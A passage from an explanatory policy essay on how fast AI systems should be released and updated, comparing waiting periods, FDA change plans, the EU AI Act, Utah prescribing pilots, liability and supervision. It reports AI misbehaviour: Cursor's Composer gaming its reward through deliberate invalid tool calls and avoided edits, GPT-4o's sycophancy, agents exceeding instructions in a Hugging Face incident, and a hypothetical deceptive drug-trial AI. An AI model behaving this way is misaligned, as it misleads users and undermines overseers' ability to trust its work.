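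Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The essay doesn't support releasing AI systems quickly regardless of risk, and Karnofsky acknowledges that his method has a serious limit, because researchers may be unable to tell how much AI helps people make weapons until models that clearly help already exist, and by then the danger may be considerable.

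### Capture and foreign competition

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics have some reason to suspect this. Amodei argues for slowing down together because companies could do so without losing their commercial positions, which would suit a company in the lead.

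Waiting periods can also hurt small companies most. A start-up with six months of cash would spend a third of it during a 60-day wait, while a large company would be little affected. But Amodei's wait applies only to developers with frontier models, and few start-ups have those. Chris Lehane (2026), who runs global affairs at OpenAI, sets out a similar position for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. OpenAI wants mandatory federal rules for the handful of companies at the frontier, and warns against rules that would entrench those companies or drive innovation overseas.

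People who want much stricter regulation also accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly by requiring rivals to adopt practices it already follows. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules, because outside evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can't restrain it. So the accusation is a good reason to keep Anthropic from designing the rules, but it isn't evidence for or against faster release.

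Foreign competition is one argument for fast release. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the most capable systems may come from developers whom American law can't reach. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies caught between falling behind and losing control. How strong this argument is depends on how close foreign rivals are and how long American companies wait. It is much weaker for ordinary products such as hiring software or medical tools, because a country can make foreign sellers follow the same rules as domestic ones.

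Pachocki regards defence as the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and the people who protect those systems need equally good models to find the weaknesses first. But Pachocki warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. The defence argument is also a better case for giving defenders early access than for releasing a model to everyone. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 customer by customer over security concerns, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

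### When a developer can't learn from its mistakes

Developers can learn from mistakes only if people survive them and the developers find out about them. A good record gives little reassurance when one failure could be catastrophic. Suppose a company has made 100 releases without a disaster. If each release had carried a 3% chance of disaster, the company would still have had about a 1-in-20 chance of getting through all 100, so its record can't rule out a risk of nearly 3% per release. That risk might be tolerable if the failure is a chatbot flattering people, but not if it could be a model taking over computer networks.

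Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that small failures usually come before large ones. The attack involving Hugging Face did little damage, and OpenAI slowed its training afterwards. This is a good reply if dangerous models fail in the same ways as weaker ones, only more severely, but OpenAI cautioned in March 2025 that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A developer also can't always undo a small failure. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that its long-running model had posted publicly, but other researchers had already copied the method. Nobody was hurt, because the method was only for training small language models more efficiently. A method for making a pathogen could do serious harm if it were copied in the same way.

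Harms that the developer can't see are a more common problem. A qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects sees only the rejection, and can't tell whether the tool treats other people of the same age or race the same way. Meanwhile, the employer may be happy with the people the tool recommends, and the developer may take this as a sign that it works. If the developer updated the tool every day, it would learn more about what employers like, but nothing about the applicants the tool wrongly rejects. In its 2022 report, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect, and more releases alone don't answer that question.

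Supporters of fast release have a strong argument against putting every AI system on the same slow schedule. Most deployed systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, and making them all wait because a few could would delay many useful fixes. If a coding assistant writes a function that doesn't run, for example, the programmer soon notices and the assistant's developer can fix the fault.

But someone still has to identify the exceptions before the harm occurs, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that developers are often wrong about where harm will come from. The exceptions can also include systems much simpler than frontier models, such as a hiring tool that does harm its maker never hears about. And one model can power both a harmless writing aid and an agent with access to a bank's computers, so a developer may need to update the two products at different speeds.

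## The case for setting speed by the kind of change

The developer of a hospital chatbot should be able to withdraw a faulty version within minutes, but perhaps it should have to wait months before letting the chatbot prescribe drugs. People who take this middle position would keep observation and repair fast for systems in every risk tier. They would slow only changes that give a system new abilities, let it act with less human supervision, or expose many more people to it.

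Their reason is that wrongly extending what a system may do can do more harm than wrongly restricting it. Needlessly rolling back a good version deprives users of some improvements for a few days, but wrongly letting a system prescribe without a doctor may injure patients, and a later rollback won't heal them. A rule can therefore require little evidence for changes that restrict what a system may do and much more for changes that extend it.

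Several regulators already have similar rules, which differ in who decides which changes may go fast and what the developer has to prove first.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For an AI device, that could mean a new application for every important retraining. With a pre-authorised change plan, the manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

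The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the three parts of a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their likely effects. Suppose a company sells a program that finds wrist fractures on X-rays and wants to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner. The plan would specify where the images come from and what share of fractures the new version must find in patients whose images were not used in training. It would also assess the main danger, that the program gets better on the new scanners and worse on the old ones.

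A plan can't cover a change to the device's intended use, so the company couldn't use one to turn its fracture program into a cancer detector. The FDA also expects a plan to list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "We will improve the model as data arrive" wouldn't qualify. If a new version fails the tests in the plan, the company can't release it under the plan.

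Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already gone through such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developer also had to confirm that the new version wasn't meaningfully worse than the original for any of the patient subgroups compared.

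Under the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a decision, but the tests still take time. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points, the manufacturer needs roughly 380 patients who have the disease. If its partner hospitals confirm ten cases a week, collecting that many takes about nine months. Reusing old scans is faster, but frequent updates then raise the risk that a useless one passes by luck. If each useless update has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one gets through. A manufacturer would struggle to produce this kind of evidence on Cursor's five-hour release cycle.

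Most manufacturers haven't used these plans yet. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, including 15 radiology devices, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The share may have risen since, because the FDA didn't publish its final guidance until December 2024 and nearly all of these companies had only a draft to work from. But a plan adds work before the first sale, which is worthwhile only for a manufacturer that expects to change its device often.

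### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider (the company responsible for the system) must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer.

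A change is substantial only if it was unforeseen and affects compliance or the intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. A hiring tool could therefore keep adjusting its rankings every night without a new assessment if its provider had described and assessed this kind of adjustment at the start.

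The Act is less clear about changes that nobody planned. The definition covers a change that affects compliance, but *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to any change that "may affect" it, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A developer often can't tell whether an update affects accuracy or fairness until it has run the tests. Under the recital's wording, that uncertainty could be enough to require a new assessment. The definition is narrower, and a recital can't override it.

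The larger difference from the American system is who checks the plan. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The maker of a hiring tool writes the plan, approves it, and later decides whether an update falls within it. An authority can inspect the documents afterwards, but nobody outside the company has to read them before the tool goes on sale. Companies may therefore be tempted to write very broad plans. The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but the strength of that limit depends on how strictly authorities interpret "detailed".

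Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Suppose a hiring tool underrates people who have taken a career break, so the employer hires 2 of them instead of 10. If the tool learns from the employer's choices, the low number counts as evidence that such people are poor candidates, and the next version may rank them even lower. A tool that retrains weekly can go through this loop 52 times a year.

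Article 15(4) doesn't limit how often a tool may retrain. The developer could comply by changing the training data rather than retraining less often, for example by having the employer interview a random sample of the applicants whom the tool ranked low. Those interviews could reveal errors in the ranking. If the developer relied on the employer's ordinary choices, retraining once a year would repeat the mistake less often but wouldn't correct it.

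### Loosening supervision in Utah

A developer can also keep a system's abilities fixed while gradually reducing human supervision. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI began issuing initial prescriptions for acne there on 5 October 2026. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the service treats only adults, excludes severe acne and offers no oral drugs. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments.

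The company's schedule, as given in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), has three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
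| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Rest of the pilot |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes closer supervision, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla must reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get the state's written approval. This is stricter than a waiting period alone, because a bad result keeps the company at its current stage no matter how much time has passed. The third stage can begin on 28 December 2026 at the earliest.

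The safety targets may be too weak to catch many problems. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, so it would probably have met the agreement target on the first day. Serious reactions to acne creams are rare, and 500 patients without one would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 170. The later sampling could also miss errors. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong, a physician who checked 100 in a month would have a 37% chance of seeing no errors. These weaknesses are tolerable for mild acne, which is partly why the company chose it, but a state that used the same numbers for heart drugs would be taking a much bigger risk.

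The state keeps some control over what the company can change. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and all the parties must sign any amendment. A software update that departed from those methods would therefore need all their signatures. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state can extend such a test twice, by a year each time, according to the office's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. The ordinary rules then apply again.

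An earlier Utah pilot got off to a worse start. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and the state approved the pilot without consulting its medical licensing board. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in its first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. When the results came out, the pilot was still in its first stage, in which doctors check the AI's work. The 91% rate would also have fallen short of Nolla's target, although the two tasks differ.

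KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that board members did help design the Nolla pilot. But Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law, and whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. If it did, the state's stages would apply in addition to the FDA's requirements.

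### Earning the road in California

In California, a manufacturer of driverless vehicles must test them with a safety driver on board, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises these rules, which the state adopted in April. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, the software and the company's operations are safe.

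Restrictions can take effect much faster. In an emergency, local officials can order vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet, its speed, or the places and weather in which it drives. If a company's cars handle fog badly, the DMV could ban them from driving in fog and leave the rest of the service running. The ban would protect people while engineers work on the software, even if their first repair fails.

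Since July, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This gives the state a source of feedback that doesn't depend on what the manufacturer chooses to measure.

The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in ten days. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 80 million miles, so a 50,000-mile test can't establish whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Ten cars would need 50 days. If their maker updated the software every week, the miles would come from seven or eight versions, and the last might have driven very little. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case,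 which the DMV must judge before it lets the company start a commercial service.

### Sorting five changes to a triage chatbot

Suppose a group of clinics uses a chatbot to ask adult patients about their symptoms. It recommends home care, an appointment or emergency treatment, and a nurse confirms each recommendation. One week the developer finds that the chatbot has begun to miss some heart attacks. It also has several improvements ready. A rule based on the kind of change might sort them like this:

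| Change | Lane | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Restore last week's version | Fast | A check that the old version still works |
| Send everyone with chest pain to emergency care | Fast, for one week | A short test, and a warning to the hospitals |
| Retrain on the nurses' corrections | Fast if a plan covers it, otherwise slow | The tests in the plan, on new patients |
| Let the chatbot send patients home without a nurse | Slow | Supervised stages, as in Utah |
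| Open the service to children | Slow | A new assessment with children's cases |

The rollback and the two slow changes are fairly easy to classify. Children have different illnesses from adults and describe them differently, so good results with adults are weak evidence of how well the chatbot will work with children. Removing the nurse takes away the person who would have caught the chatbot's mistakes. Under the AI Act, either change would probably be a substantial modification if the developer hadn't planned it from the start.

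The chest pain rule is a harder case because it looks purely cautious. If the clinics see 10,000 patients a day and 3% of them mention chest pain, the rule sends 300 people a day to emergency departments. Perhaps 30 need to be there. The other 270 could delay treatment for seriously ill patients, so the rule should expire after a week unless someone reviews it. Because restrictions can also do harm, the fast lane shouldn't admit every change that makes a system more careful.

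Retraining is the hardest kind of change to assign a speed to. The nurses' corrections contain useful information about the chatbot's mistakes. But if the nurses have begun to trust the chatbot and approve its advice without thinking, corrections will be missing where the chatbot is most persuasive. Article 15(4) addresses this feedback loop. The developer could have a second nurse judge some cases without seeing the chatbot's recommendation, and include those judgements in the training data.

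### Small changes with large effects

Critics object that nobody can sort changes reliably in advance. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace which functions depend on an edited line. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that improves its performance on one task can change its performance on others. A new line in a system prompt can also affect every conversation.

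The failures from the first section fit this objection well. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o added no new tools, permissions or group of users, and neither did Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep replies short. A rule that slowed only new capability, autonomy or exposure would have let both changes ship quickly, along with the edit to Grok's prompt.

Defenders answer that the fast lane should still include tests. A manufacturer with an FDA plan has to pass the plan's tests before every release. Broad enough tests would probably have caught the fault in Claude Code, but not the one in GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no test for flattery. Tests set in advance will keep missing the same kinds of failure unless the regulator makes the company add a test after each new kind.

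A better answer is to sort changes by their measured effects. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to do this for general-purpose models, to help decide when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. An assessor can directly compare the two versions' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions, or can use a proxy based on how the developer altered the model. A proxy takes less work, but it has the original problem that a small alteration may change behaviour a lot.

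The triage developer could keep 10,000 past cases and run every new version on them. If an update changed the recommendation in only 20 cases, nurses could review all of them that afternoon. If it changed 800, the update would go to the slow lane whatever its purpose. The developer should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment. If it compared each version with the previous day's instead, 50 updates that each changed 1% of the recommendations could together change about 40% without any single update looking large. Wang's waiting period uses a similar comparison.

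This method works best for narrow products. A triage chatbot chooses among three recommendations, and in many cases doctors can later find out whether the choice was right. Fibresolve is even narrower because it looks for one disease. A general chatbot writes free text on any subject, so nearly every answer changes a little with each version, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. Ten thousand saved conversations might also include very few people whom flattery could hurt.

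For general chatbots, the fast lane would have to be small. Rollbacks belong in it because users have already tried the old version and its faults are mostly known. Temporary restrictions, such as turning off a tool, belong in it too. Retraining on user ratings, even when intended as a repair, doesn't belong there until developers have tests broad enough to detect what else has changed. Under such a rule, a developer could still stop a harmful version within hours, but replacing it permanently might take weeks.

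## The case against building rules on risk tiers

Amodei's waiting period and a rule based on the kind of change both require someone to decide in advance which systems or changes are dangerous. Critics of risk tiers doubt that anyone can do this well enough to base a law on it. They would tie the pace of release to something else, such as the damages a company expects to pay, a supervisor's opinion of the whole company, or how well the rest of society can defend itself.

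### Policy choices that look like measurements

To regulate a harm as a risk, an agency has to estimate its likelihood and size. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, by the legal scholar Kaminski, argues that this works better for some harms than for others. Nobody can measure unfairness or lost dignity the way an inspector measures how much of a toxic chemical is in a river. An agency may therefore ignore such harms, or choose a number to stand in for them.

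Choosing a number can settle a political question without anyone noticing. Kaminski uses Wendy Wagner's term "science charade" for cases where experts present a policy choice as a technical one. For example, regulators judging carcinogens in food from animal studies used a factor of one hundred to convert the results to people. The factor was based more on intuition than on any experiment, though it looked scientific.

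Fairness tests for hiring tools have the same problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and past records suggest that 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A tool that recommends those 70 people matches the records, but it picks men two and a half times as often as women. Recommending 35 of each would make the rates equal, but the tool would then pass over 15 men with good records for 15 women with weaker ones. The records may also reflect past discrimination. Whoever writes a fairness standard has to choose between these results, and the draft AI Act that Kaminski studied left much of that work to private standards bodies.

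Fast feedback doesn't correct a badly chosen target. Kaminski describes a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It used patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the program underrated their needs and missed more than half of the Black patients it should have found. Retraining it every night on new cost data might have improved its cost predictions, but it would still have used cost as a proxy for illness.

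Kaminski also thinks the draft Act's tiers were probably too sharply divided. It banned some systems, imposed a long list of duties on others, and left the rest almost unregulated, so a small difference in classification could greatly change what a developer had to do.

Risk regulation can also be slow to account for new harms. When someone sues over a new kind of harm, the court's decision can inform later rules. Without lawsuits, an agency may keep checking for the harms that worried people when the law was written. The agency can revise its rules as it learns more, but the companies it regulates may gain control of the revisions.

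Kaminski still sees good reasons for some risk regulation, because victims of AI often can't prove what caused their injury or afford experts to explain it. The article suggests wider use of other tools, including bans, licences with conditions, and thresholds at which a system must shut down. Dropping tiers wouldn't remove the policy choices. A jury deciding whether a hiring tool was unfair makes much the same choice as a standards body, but after hearing from the rejected applicant.

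### Making developers pay for the risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rely mainly on lawsuits. AI developers create risks for other people, and Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that they should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law already treats blasting with dynamite this way.

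Companies would then decide when to release a product by comparing the sales they would lose by waiting another week with the damages that another week of testing might help them avoid. A company whose product writes birthday poems would expect to pay little in damages and could update it every hour, while a company about to give an agent access to bank accounts would have more reason to wait. Weil adds that strict liability rewards developers for inventing new safety methods, while ordinary negligence law only requires them to follow established ones.

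The main difficulty, Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. Weil proposes charging companies for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into joining, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

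This could change the decision of the $100 billion company that skipped $200 million of testing because it would save only $100 million on average. Under Weil's rule, a near miss would cost the company another $1 billion, the expected cost of the accident it risked. If testing would also prevent the near miss, the company gains by testing when the chance of a near miss happening and reaching court is above 10%. If the chance is only 2%, the company would still release without testing. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works poorly when such near misses are unlikely.

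American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The jury would also have to put a number on a catastrophe that never happened, which is open to Kaminski's objection about false precision. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same guess, and has to do so before a failure has shown how dangerous the system is.

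Lawsuits also take time. If one lasted three years, a developer on Cursor's five-hour cycle could release more than 5,000 versions before it ended. Weil answers that companies respond to the damages they expect, so legislatures should make the rules clear early. The EU is about to try a narrower form of strict liability. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, strict liability can apply to defective AI systems in products marketed after 9 December 2026, according to *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*.

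Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil's February 2026 Harvard Law School talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, still included this requirement. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy or enough money to insure itself couldn't deploy the model. But setting the amount of coverage would require ranking models by capability, which brings back capability-based tiers in another form.

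Insurers may not want this job. Verisk writes standard policy language for most American commercial insurers and has published forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to *The coverage gap*, a 2026 newsletter article. Many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If insurers won't sell cover, Weil's requirement could block safe products along with dangerous ones. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if the cost of insuring them rises by more than the value of the extra safety.

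Liability is weakest where nobody can trace the harm. A rejected applicant who never learns why the tool ranked them low won't sue. In another example, from Weil, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta liable. This is a serious gap in any system meant to control the pace of release, because a company can push its rivals to hurry without paying for the accidents that follow.

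### Supervising the whole company

Weil was answering an article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan later described what such regulation could look like. They would regulate the large developer as a whole, and their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to this year.

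Critics of risk tiers argue that a developer that keeps changing its models after release is more like a bank than a drug company. Regulators can approve each drug because the company usually can't do anything later to make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous. They watch the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add a substantial risk of severe harm. This avoids having to define what counts as a new model, because the developer would disclose such a decision whether it called the result a new model or an update.

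Rules triggered by training compute are harder to apply to systems that keep changing. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, for instance, lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to serve those users counts as training. A rule triggered directly by dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

A supervisor's control over the pace of releases would depend on its powers, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. If companies only had to file reports, they would still choose their own release dates. At the other extreme, the supervisor could inspect them as closely as nuclear regulators inspect power plants. It could then let a company with good security and a record of catching its own faults release freely, while making a careless rival wait for permission to release a similar product.

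But even a powerful supervisor can't examine everything. If a company reports 300 changes in a month and the supervisor has staff to examine 15, somebody has to choose which 15. Kaminski describes how regulators elsewhere score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and send their inspectors accordingly, a style that began with Britain's Hampton Report of 2005. These are tiers too, but mistakes in them may do less damage than mistakes in statutory tiers. A supervisor that scores a product wrongly wastes an inspection or misses a problem it might find next month, while a developer whose product is in the wrong statutory tier may have the wrong legal duties for years.

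A supervisor's discretion has its own dangers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A company can't easily prepare for a test without knowing what it is. Relying on companies' own safety rules is also risky. ARI says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

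The approach also leaves out most deployed AI. A start-up that makes a hiring tool will never spend $1 billion a year on research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they aren't trying to regulate such narrow systems. They also admit they have no very good answer if cheaper models behind the frontier become able to help people make biological weapons.

### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect powerful AI abilities to spread, so they put less faith in controlling who builds or releases a model. They also think a model often lacks the information to detect misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email can look like any other work message, and the model writes it without access to the page. To avoid writing phishing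 emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious sites are better defences, and they work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it allows exceptions such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to make. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others outside it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. The sycophantic GPT-4o supports this reply. An email scanner can stop a phishing message, but no comparable tool stopped ChatGPT's flattery from reaching users, and OpenAI had to repair the product itself.

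*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also criticizes use-based tiers. It argues that calling all of hiring "high-risk" may be a category error, because tasks within hiring can differ more in risk than one field does from another. For example, a program that turns a scanned CV into text carries less risk than one that decides whom to reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For biological weapons, this includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For computer security, it includes paying people to report flaws and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their own systems. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points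 out that tools for finding software flaws surpassed unaided humans years ago and became a standard part of defence, though anyone could download them.

Under this approach, developers could release as fast as they liked unless defenders needed a head start. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals take six weeks to install a repair. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have at least six weeks to exploit each flaw. If defenders get it three months earlier, they can repair many of the flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could give defenders that time, though they think restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Someone would still have to decide which models defenders need early.

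Defences also cost money, and people who don't profit from the model pay much of that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government has invested too little in resilience and is bad at the patient coordination resilience requires. If nobody pays for the defences, their policy amounts to letting companies release models when they like.

The case in "AI as Normal Technology" is weaker for harm that starts inside an AI company. The 2025 paper called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discussed, partly because a system has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. A company racing to build its next model may skip that step for the tools its own staff use. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had already gone far beyond their instructions.

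In their 2026 essay, they don't rule out all restrictions, but they want stronger justification when a measure acts before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's proposed wait would act before there is clear evidence of harm, but it would go through Congress and would not restrict public release. By these criteria, it is easier to justify than a licence for every release.

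## Does fast feedback itself cause harm?

A developer that retrains a model on its users' reactions can reward the wrong behavior, or release a version to everyone before anyone has checked it properly. If people reward flattery, the model will learn to flatter, whether new versions come out every day or every year. A waiting period would leave more time for checks, but it would do little about a bad reward, which is how most of the well-documented failures began.

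### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor has published the clearest description of a very fast feedback cycle. Its software records how programmers respond to the work of Composer, its coding model, and turns those responses into rewards, which are scores that the model is trained to raise. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from use of the current version and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it about five hours after the cycle began.

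Cursor measured the results with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and that response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but a company that ships several versions a day can add to them quickly.

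The company also found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score in a way its designers didn't intend. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid calls. In one case, Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

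In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and it edited less often. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. The share of edits that programmers kept might not have revealed the problem, since programmers should keep a larger share when the model attempts only safe edits.

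Both faults came from mistakes in the scoring, so a developer that retrained once a month with the same scoring would probably have run into them too. Similar faults also appeared in training without live users. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, when trained on simulated tasks, the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or used the terminal and ignored its other tools. Cursor adds rewards to correct such habits when it sees them.

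Jackson and colleagues argue that speed makes this kind of training safer in one respect. Feedback on an old version describes behaviour that the current model may no longer show, and training on it can keep reinforcing a behaviour that is no longer useful. With a five-hour cycle, nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training.

They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for faults that a programmer notices immediately. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole may not be found for months. By then the model could have earned thousands of rewards for writing code with the same hole.

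### How GPT-4o came to flatter people

OpenAI's cycle was much slower. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, when it withdrew the sycophantic version in April 2025. That version's sycophancy would be hard to explain if fast retraining were the main cause of such failures.

In the longer of its two accounts, OpenAI mostly blames the mix of rewards. It already scored the model's answers in several ways, including whether they were correct, helpful and safe. The April update added users' ratings to these scores, changed the model's memory of past conversations and brought in fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

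The release tests were badly suited to finding sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, whereas someone who wants to hear that their angry email is justified usually has no malicious intent. Staff had discussed this risk for some time, but nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Some testers felt uneasy anyway, but OpenAI relied on the good results from its user trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

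That trial was almost certain to look good because OpenAI judged it partly by the same ratings it had just added to training. Running it for three months would have produced more ratings of the same kind. A delay would have helped only if the company had used it to investigate the testers' doubts.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

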